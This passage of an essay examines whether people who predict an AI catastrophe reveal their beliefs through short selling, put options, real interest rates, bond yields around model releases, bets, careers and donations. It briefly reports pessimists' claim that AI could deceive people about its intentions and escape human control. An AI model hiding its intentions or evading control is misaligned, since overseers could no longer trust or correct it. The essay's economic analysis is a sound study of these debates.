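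A short seller can lose money even if they know the exact date of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a pessimist has $50,000 in January 2027 and knows that AI will kill everyone in January 2030. She sells short $50,000 worth of a fund that tracks the stock market. Her account now holds $100,000 in cash, and she owes shares worth $50,000. AI then drives share prices up by 30% a year. Her broker requires the cash in her account to be at least 130% of the value of the shares she owes.

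Ignoring interest and dividends, she reaches the limit in about August 2028, when the shares are worth $76,900 and she has $23,100 of her own money left. If she can't add more, the broker closes the position. She has lost more than half her savings 17 months before the end she predicted, so she has less to spend in the meantime than if she had never traded.

A crash in January 2030 wouldn't have helped her much either. By then the shares would have been worth about $109,900, and a 60% fall would have brought them down to $43,900. If she had managed to keep the position open, she would have gained only about $6,000, and after a 50% fall she would still have had a loss.

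Many pessimists expect this kind of boom, so they buy shares instead. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias answers Cowen by reporting that people worried about AI safety mostly give him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. Pessimists think that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone. Yglesias argues that the first belief matters more to an investor, and that its opposite is the belief that AI is a bubble. Remmelt Ellen's bet on a crash in the AI market was a bet on a bubble in this sense.

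This explains why pessimists don't short the market, but a profit on Nvidia isn't evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, points out that these investors have bet on AI becoming big and influential but not on it becoming deadly. Yglesias himself finds it a little embarrassing that the pessimists' view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism.

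### The price of crash insurance

Cowen's puts avoid the short seller's problem, because a pessimist can hold them alongside shares and no broker can force a sale. Puts bought each year can also be based on that year's higher share prices, so they would still pay out if a crash followed a boom. But waiting for a crash is expensive. A blogger who looked for a hedge after Cowen's 2024 post noted that a fund that bets on market volatility had lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Even the Covid crash of 2020 only raised the fund to its level of about three and a half years earlier.

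Whether the options are a good buy depends on how likely a catastrophe is to give investors some warning. Suppose an option pays $100,000 if the market crashes within a year, and the chance of a crash from ordinary causes is 5%. The average payout from ordinary crashes is then $5,000. Sellers of such options usually charge more than they expect to pay out, so suppose the price is $5,750.

A pessimist might put the chance of AI catastrophe over the next ten years at 20%, but think only one catastrophe in four would cause a crash while exchanges still worked. AI would then add about half a percentage point to their estimate of the chance of a crash each year. The expected payout would be $5,500, so they would expect to lose $250 on each option. If they thought three catastrophes in four would cause such a crash, the expected payout would be $6,500 and they would expect to gain $750 on each.

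Cowen could reply that $250 a year is a reasonable price for insurance, since money may be especially useful in a crisis. People buy fire insurance at an expected loss for the same reason. But buying the puts is then a matter of prudence, and someone can believe in a 20% chance of catastrophe and still decide that the insurance costs too much.

### How much warning there would be

At a conference in Berkeley in 2024, several pessimists insisted to Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because AI would be able to deceive people about its intentions. He replied that if prices won't fall even partly beforehand, nothing that happens in the meantime will persuade more investors. "They are predicting that their own ideas will not spread any further," he wrote, and took this as a sign that their argument was weak.

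Yudkowsky had already given the pessimists' best answer in 2023, in a debate about interest rates. A trader usually profits from foresight because everyone else later sees what happened and prices adjust, which can't occur if AI kills everyone. A professional who bets on doom will either die with everyone else or be embarrassed and lose their job. He therefore concluded that prices show only that traders don't expect most people to become convinced within the next few years that they are about to die.

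A stock market that doesn't fall isn't proof that nobody changed their mind about the risk, because investors could become more frightened of AI and more excited about its profits at the same time, leaving share prices high. But a trader betting against the market doesn't need everyone to agree that the end is near. It would be enough for a minority of investors to become frightened, or for a government to shut down data centers after an accident.

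In February 2026, Citrini Research published a blog post imagining that by 2028 AI had pushed unemployment above 10% and set off a financial crisis. The post briefly unsettled Wall Street and pushed down software shares, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Cowen dismissed the post as "incorrect right off the bat", but other people's selling supports his claim that fear of AI can be tradable. The post was about jobs and spending, though, so the reaction to it is weaker evidence of how investors would respond to a threat of extinction.

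Covid is another example of a disaster whose beginning investors could profit from. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had reported huge profits from anticipating the panic in early 2020. Dai had only needed to guess that people would soon notice the virus and that crash insurance would become more expensive. Yudkowsky thought almost nobody had foreseen that share prices would then recover rapidly and that high inflation would follow. A pessimist about AI would have to choose both the right trade and the right time to sell.

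Krishnan at first suspected that the pessimists were wrong to say there was no trade to make. He suggested renewing long-dated puts, betting on volatility, or paying a bank to design an "AI Collapse Linked Note", which he thought would cost a few million dollars. But he came to agree with Yudkowsky that someone who expects the end to be sudden, and can't say when or how it will come, has almost nothing to bet on. Cowen's challenge works much better against people who expect years of accidents, cyberattacks and political turmoil first.

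Some pessimists reply that markets are bad at pricing rare, distant risks. Cowen answers that this should make put options cheap, which is more reason to buy them. He is right if the market corrects its mistake before the catastrophe, but otherwise the options can be underpriced and still never pay out.

### What interest rates say about doom and growth

Share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI, because hopes of profit raise them and fears of disaster lower them. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, which should rise if investors expect either outcome. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save, and people who expect to be rich have little reason to. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers must pay higher rates.

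Their 2023 forum post uses a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including because they may not live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to spending that varies from year to year. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If people were certain that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%. A yearly chance of extinction adds roughly its own size to *ρ*, so a 5% chance would raise the rate by about five percentage points.

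Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022, American 10-year and 30-year real rates were both 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. They estimated that if investors were mistaken, traders could make at least $1 trillion in American government bonds alone by betting that rates would rise.

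The evidence for the link between real interest rates and growth is fairly good. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in four rich countries, and found similar results using surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. For extinction, it had to rely on evidence about individual deaths. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. This supports the idea that people who expect to die sooner save less, but nobody has seen how an economy behaves when everyone expects to die together.

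Later theory has weakened the argument about growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In such a model, AI can shift wealth toward owners of risky investments. If buyers of safe bonds expect to lose their wages, they save more, even as the economy booms. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality but thought it would only dampen the rise in rates, because the newly rich would want to spend.

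### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether news about AI moves interest rates. In the July 2026 version, they examined American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Under the original theory, yields (the returns bonds offer at their current price) should have risen if each release had made doom or explosive growth seem likelier. Yields instead fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release.

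Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi compared these falls with what happened around randomly chosen dates. The overall result was statistically significant at the 5% level over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days on either side. They then separated the 17 releases after which the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier from the other 13. The falls were concentrated around those 17, and yields showed no significant change around the rest.

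One reading is that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either disaster or limitless abundance. If the smaller chance of an extreme outcome were the whole explanation, the average release would have to cut its yearly probability by about 0.1 percentage points in a simple model. Over 30 releases this adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the low interest rates of 2022.

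Other explanations don't require investors to become more pessimistic about growth or less worried about doom. Maresca's model is one. Another is that wealthy people who profit from AI may put much of the money into safe bonds. Three finance economists discuss the same puzzle in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, and have proposed that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts against this proposal.

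The results may also depend on which releases are studied. Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The overall effect of AI news could therefore be smaller than the results for the four companies suggest. Neither the American stock market nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern around the 30 dates, so someone who shorted shares before each release would not have reliably profited.

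These studies measure how real rates change, but the 2023 argument was about how low they were. Real rates have risen a little since then. At the start of 2026, the American 10-year real rate was roughly 2% and the 30-year rate was roughly 2.5%. Government borrowing and central bank policy could easily account for the increase.

Such rates are hard to reconcile with investors widely expecting doom soon. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is almost 7% a year, which under the Ramsey rule should add about seven percentage points to the 10-year rate. But a 20% chance spread over 30 years is only about 0.7% a year. An extra 0.7 points could go unnoticed in a rate of 2.5%, so a moderate pessimist's view may be roughly consistent with bond prices.

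## What accepting or refusing a bet shows about belief

Bond prices show at most what investors expect as a group, but someone who challenges a pessimist to bet usually wants to know whether that person believes what they say. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the pessimist's reply should change an onlooker's view.

Suppose some people who predict an AI catastrophe sincerely believe it is likely, while others are bluffing and privately think it much less likely. Suppose also, for illustration, that sincere believers refuse 90% of offers to bet and bluffers refuse 99%. A refusal is then 1.1 times as likely from a bluffer as from a sincere believer, so an onlooker who thought there was a 50% chance that someone was bluffing should raise that estimate to only about 52% if the person refuses. An acceptance is ten times as likely from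 a sincere believer, so it should lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%.

It would take about 24 independent refusals to outweigh one acceptance. But someone who never gambles will refuse every offer for the same reason, so an onlooker learns almost nothing from their refusals after the first.

These ratios depend on who receives the offer and what else they could gain from it. The figures in the table are also invented.

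| Who receives the offer | Sincere believers who refuse | Bluffers who refuse | A refusal multiplies the odds of bluffing by | An acceptance multiplies the odds of sincerity by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who rarely bets | 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 10 |
| Someone who bets often | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 8 |
| A campaigner who wants publicity | 70% | 85% | 1.2 | 2 |

Caplan's suspicion of people who refuse bets makes sense for frequent bettors like himself, but most people rarely bet. Even Kwa, who was willing to consider some bets, turned down one he agreed looked favorable. A person's betting habits can also change. The Econlib writer who compared the betting norm to a schoolyard dare noted that some of his reasons for refusing would not have applied when he was 30.

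Hanson defends suspicion of people who refuse to bet in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*. He argues that we are right to be more suspicious of a charity or government agency the more it seems to evade incentives for accuracy. The comparison works only if honest people seldom refuse. If honest charities refuse an audit 5% of the time and dishonest ones 80% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 16. But charities expect audits, while most people don't expect to have to bet on their opinions.

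### Belief without betting

Some philosophers once hoped to define a degree of belief as the odds at which a person would bet. Ramsey, who did much to develop the idea, warned that proposing a bet may change the person's opinion, much as placing a charge in an electric field to measure the field can disturb it.

Lina Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz examined a related difficulty in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. A person may think a claim is more or less likely to be true if they bet on it. A writer might see a 60% chance of finishing a book by December but a 90% chance if she bet $1,000 on it, because she would work harder. The odds she would accept then overstate how likely she thinks she is to finish without the bet. Colbourn's bet could have the opposite effect, since the money went to a campaign to prevent the event he was betting on, though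 €10,000 is unlikely to change the chance of extinction much.

Eriksson and Alan Hájek had made a more basic objection in 2007. They imagined a Zen Buddhist monk who thinks rain is more likely than snow but has no preferences about what happens. No bet could measure his credences, because he doesn't care whether he wins. They concluded that a credence can't be a disposition to bet.

People may value money more in some circumstances than in others. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered. If she thinks his chance of recovery is 50% and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, she will bet as if the chance were 67%.

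The same thing happens in reverse when money would be worth less after the event. If *v* is again the relative value of a dollar after the event, someone with credence *p* in an AI disaster makes small bets as if their credence were

*pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of disaster at 35% but thinks a dollar would be worth a quarter as much afterward. They will bet as if the chance were about 12%. An optimist who believes the chance is about 12% and expects money to keep its value will accept and refuse the same small bets, so a challenger can't tell the two apart, whatever odds they offer.

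*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes an extreme case in which a political expert believes that a candidate she loathes will win. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff afterward would matter to her. She will therefore bet on his opponent, and anyone who uses her bets as a forecast will expect the opponent to win. Kokotajlo was in a similar position when he said money would be useless to him after a point of no return.

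Economists have known about this problem for decades. Robert Aumann raised it in letters to Leonard Savage, whose theory of probability infers beliefs from choices. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it" until someone found something better.

Tsakas proposes a way around this problem, using bets on a second event that the bettor has no reason to care about once she knows the outcome of the first. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife makes two bets on which he received, one that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he stays paralyzed. Within each bet, a dollar is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, so the odds she accepts do show what she believes.

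Say her bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and 30% if he didn't. The two must average out to the known 50%, so if *R* is her credence in his recovery,

0.6*R* + 0.3(1 − *R*) = 0.5,

and *R* is two thirds. This method could in principle measure beliefs about an AI disaster that people would survive, if someone could find a suitable second event. It can't measure a belief in extinction, because one of the two bets would count only if nobody were left to collect.

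Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence beyond the choices people make, such as their preferences in hypothetical situations. The simplest alternative is to ask people what they believe. But a bluffer can lie without risking money, which is the problem the bet was supposed to solve. Still, a challenger can also ask how useful the winnings would be, which a refusal alone doesn't show.

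### Fans who turn down free money

A person may also refuse a bet because accepting would feel like wanting the wrong side to win. Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick tested this in six studies for *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016). They asked Americans to bet against presidential candidates they supported or against their favorite teams in baseball, football, college basketball and college hockey. Such a bet is an emotional hedge because it pays the supporter some money if the candidate or team loses.

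In two of the studies, the researchers offered college sports fans a real bet in which they would receive $5 if their team lost and pay nothing if it won. More than 45% refused. For anyone who sees even a 10% chance of defeat, the offer is worth 50 cents on average. Taken as evidence of belief, these refusals would mean that almost half the fans were certain their team would win.

The researchers concluded that fans refused because they didn't want to act against something central to their identity. They found that neither optimism nor a general dislike of hedging explained the refusals. They also found no evidence that superstition or a moral aversion to profiting from suffering explained them, and fans were happy to gamble on the misery of a rival team's supporters. Fans were more willing to hedge when the reward was larger. Comparing the bet to insurance didn't overcome their reluctance,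 according to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*.

England supporters at the 2018 soccer World Cup were also reluctant to bet against their team. Those who had not hedged with such a bet were much less happy after an England defeat, while the happiness of those who had hedged was steadier.

Some devoted fans do bet against their team. *An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams*, which draws on 190 survey responses and two focus groups, describes "hedgers" who do so because they are fans and want some compensation if the team loses. So a devoted fan may accept or refuse such a bet for reasons that have little to do with the team's chances.

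Someone who has spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might feel disloyal betting that it will happen. If pessimists behave like the sports fans, many would refuse such a bet even on excellent terms. But pessimists may also identify with their own warnings, as a fan does with a team, and betting on catastrophe would then express loyalty. An optimist who works at an AI company might feel disloyal betting on catastrophe, even as a sensible hedge. The experiments show how strong such motives can be when $5 is at stake, but not which would be stronger in an argument about AI, or whether they would matter much with $10,000 at stake.

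### Colbourn's publicity

Critics in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* thought that Colbourn's wish to signal his concern made his bet with Grilo poor evidence of what he believed. One said it was slightly bad to present a bet as a judgment about the facts while expecting to lose money and mainly hoping to make up for it with publicity. This critic had worried about the same problem in prediction markets, especially those with few traders, but gave Colbourn credit for being unusually open about his motive. Another agreed that using bets as signals makes it harder to tell what people really think.

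Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, given how likely he thought doom was and his hopes for his investments. He wanted the sum to be large because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet of this kind, and he thought another small one would have less impact. He would count the bet as a win if the attention it drew persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

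The critics are right that publicity weakens the evidence. Grilo's €10,000 went to PauseAI, but suppose someone in Colbourn's place values that donation as much as having €10,000 of their own, which could earn 5% a year. If they put the chance of extinction at 50%, they come out about €2,000 ahead on average without any publicity. If they put it at 10%, they expect to repay €18,000 and lose about €6,000, but would still accept if the publicity were worth more than that loss to them, as it easily could be for an active campaigner.

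But a campaigner who thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to pay thousands of euros to publicize it. The bet is therefore good evidence that Colbourn considers the danger serious, but much weaker evidence that he puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at around 50% rather than 10%.

### Noah Smith's pizza bets

Two bets by the economist Noah Smith show even more clearly how a bet can mislead an onlooker. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), he described betting Brad DeLong, another economist, that American inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. DeLong gave him 50:1 odds, so someone who knew only of this bet would infer that Smith put the chance above about 2%. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay under 5%, giving Chovanec 25:1 odds.

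The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it didn't, he would owe DeLong one dinner and win one from Chovanec. He couldn't lose overall, so he could take both bets whatever he believed about inflation. He said he bet DeLong largely to publicize how low inflation was and to have an excuse to eat at a restaurant he liked, and bet Chovanec so that he could write about it.

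Smith argued more generally that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. Inflation reduces the value of savings, so a person with large savings might bet on high inflation as insurance while thinking it unlikely. He also imagined betting that Sarah Palin would become president, to partly compensate for his sadness if she did. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Smith's post recalled that Stephen Hawking had bet against the existence of black holes, which he had spent years studying. Winning would have consoled him a little if they had turned out not to exist.

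Similarly, an employee with a fortune in AI shares might bet that AI progress will stall. If progress continues, her shares gain many times what she loses on the bet.

Cowen went further, writing on Twitter that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." Caplan answered in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can tell from a stranger's investments what they think about economic policy, or even about finance. Most people also leave their investments alone for years. Caplan wrote that Cowen changes his mind a hundred times a day but hasn't changed his simple financial strategy in years.

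Caplan thinks people keep different parts of their lives in separate mental accounts. They may barely think about inflation when they choose a pension fund, but they almost certainly think about it when they bet on it. He concedes that sophisticated investors and clever arbitrageurs may behave as Smith describes. Tabarrok argued similarly in *Bets and Beliefs* that portfolios would reveal beliefs only if trading were free and there were an asset for every possible future, whereas bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily."

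A reader of Econlib's *bets beat the market epistemically* added that even someone who saw every press release before other investors did would guess the market's reaction correctly only 77% of the time. An investor who is right about the news can therefore lose money when a direct bet on the news would have paid.

Caplan and Tabarrok have the better argument about bets that people accept. Few people who stake $100 on AI are making an elaborate hedge, and Smith's bets are memorable partly because they were unusual. In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado wrote that everyone in the debate accepted Smith's point about single bets. But Caplan's further claim that a normal person who refuses to bet is being "shifty as a weasel" doesn't follow. If people keep separate mental accounts, many will also have a rule against gambling, and they may apply it without asking whether a particular bet is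 favorable.

### Small chances of large losses

A yes-or-no bet also leaves out how bad the outcome would be. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, explained the difference in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001). He told colleagues that the stock market would probably rise over the following week, with a probability of about 70%, yet he had bet heavily on a fall. If a rise would be about 1% and a fall about 10%, the average result is

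0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10% = −2.3%.

At even odds, Taleb should have bet that the market would rise, but he was right to prepare his own investments for a fall.

People who worry about AI may be in the same position. Suppose two people see a 10% chance that AI will cause at least $100 billion of damage in the next decade. One thinks such a disaster would cost about $200 billion, and the other about $50 trillion. The first therefore has an expected loss of $20 billion and the second $5 trillion, but they have nothing to bet on if the only question is whether damage will pass $100 billion. Further bets on whether it would pass $1 trillion or $10 trillion would capture most of their disagreement, except about disasters so large that nobody could collect.

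Defenders of AI pessimists make a similar point about nuclear war. Many people feared it during the Cold War but still paid into pensions and took out mortgages, and few would now call them hypocrites. Someone who put the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year would have expected about a one-third chance of one within 40 years. That is frightening enough to justify campaigning for arms control, but each year there was still a 99% chance of no war, so it made sense to keep saving for a pension.

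The economist Joel Slemrod reported in 1986 that Americans tended to save less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. This pattern in national figures can't show whether any particular person was sincere, but it suggests that worried people can adjust their plans without doing anything extreme.

The comparison with nuclear war is a better defense of pessimists who think the yearly risk is low. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year has about as much reason to keep a pension as someone who gave the same odds on nuclear war. But a person who expects to die within three years should be living quite differently, and it is fair to ask why they aren't.

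### Forecasts, careers, donations and savings

Public forecasts can test what people believe without an opponent or a stake. A common method penalizes each forecast by the square of its distance from the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 35% and reports 35% expects a penalty of about 0.23. If they exaggerate and report 60%, the expected penalty rises to 0.29. Whatever probability someone believes, reporting it gives them the lowest expected penalty, whereas a bettor reveals only which side of the odds they are on.

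Paying people for accurate forecasts works best when they care only about their score. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) uses theory and an experiment to study how paid forecasts can become biased when the payments are larger, when forecasters have a financial stake in the event, and when they can hedge. For example, a cautious employee whose shares will rise if an AI model succeeds might understate its chance of success so that her forecast pays more if the shares fall.

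A record of 100 scored forecasts is much better evidence of a person's judgment than one bet. It is weaker evidence of their sincerity about extinction, because nobody will score that forecast if extinction happens. Someone can be excellent at predicting next year's AI test results but poor at judging whether AI will escape human control.

Career choices can cost much more than a typical bet. A researcher who leaves a job paying $500,000 a year for one paying $100,000 gives up $2 million over five years. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he thought the freedom to criticize OpenAI was important, but it doesn't show what probability he gave to a catastrophe or when he expected one. People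 also choose jobs for the colleagues, the status and the work itself, so a career in AI safety isn't always a sacrifice.

Donations have a similar weakness. A person who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone may give as much to prevent it as someone who thinks the chance is 60%, because the expected loss is enormous even at 2%. Donations can also lag behind beliefs. When Grilo announced his bet with Colbourn, 78% of everything he had ever donated had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. By then he thought extinction extremely unlikely and preferred to give to animal welfare. Someone judging him by his past donations would have taken him for a pessimist.

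Savings are the hardest of these choices to interpret. Some people save too little because they are impatient, others save a lot because they are cautious, and some have a pension only because their employer enrolled them. Colbourn's plan to keep about half of his wealth for the long term would equally suit an optimist who wanted to give away the other half.

Caplan has argued that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow massively, but his reply to Cowen gives good reason to doubt this. If most people hardly change their investments when their beliefs change, a pessimist's ordinary mortgage and pension are weak evidence that the pessimism is fake.
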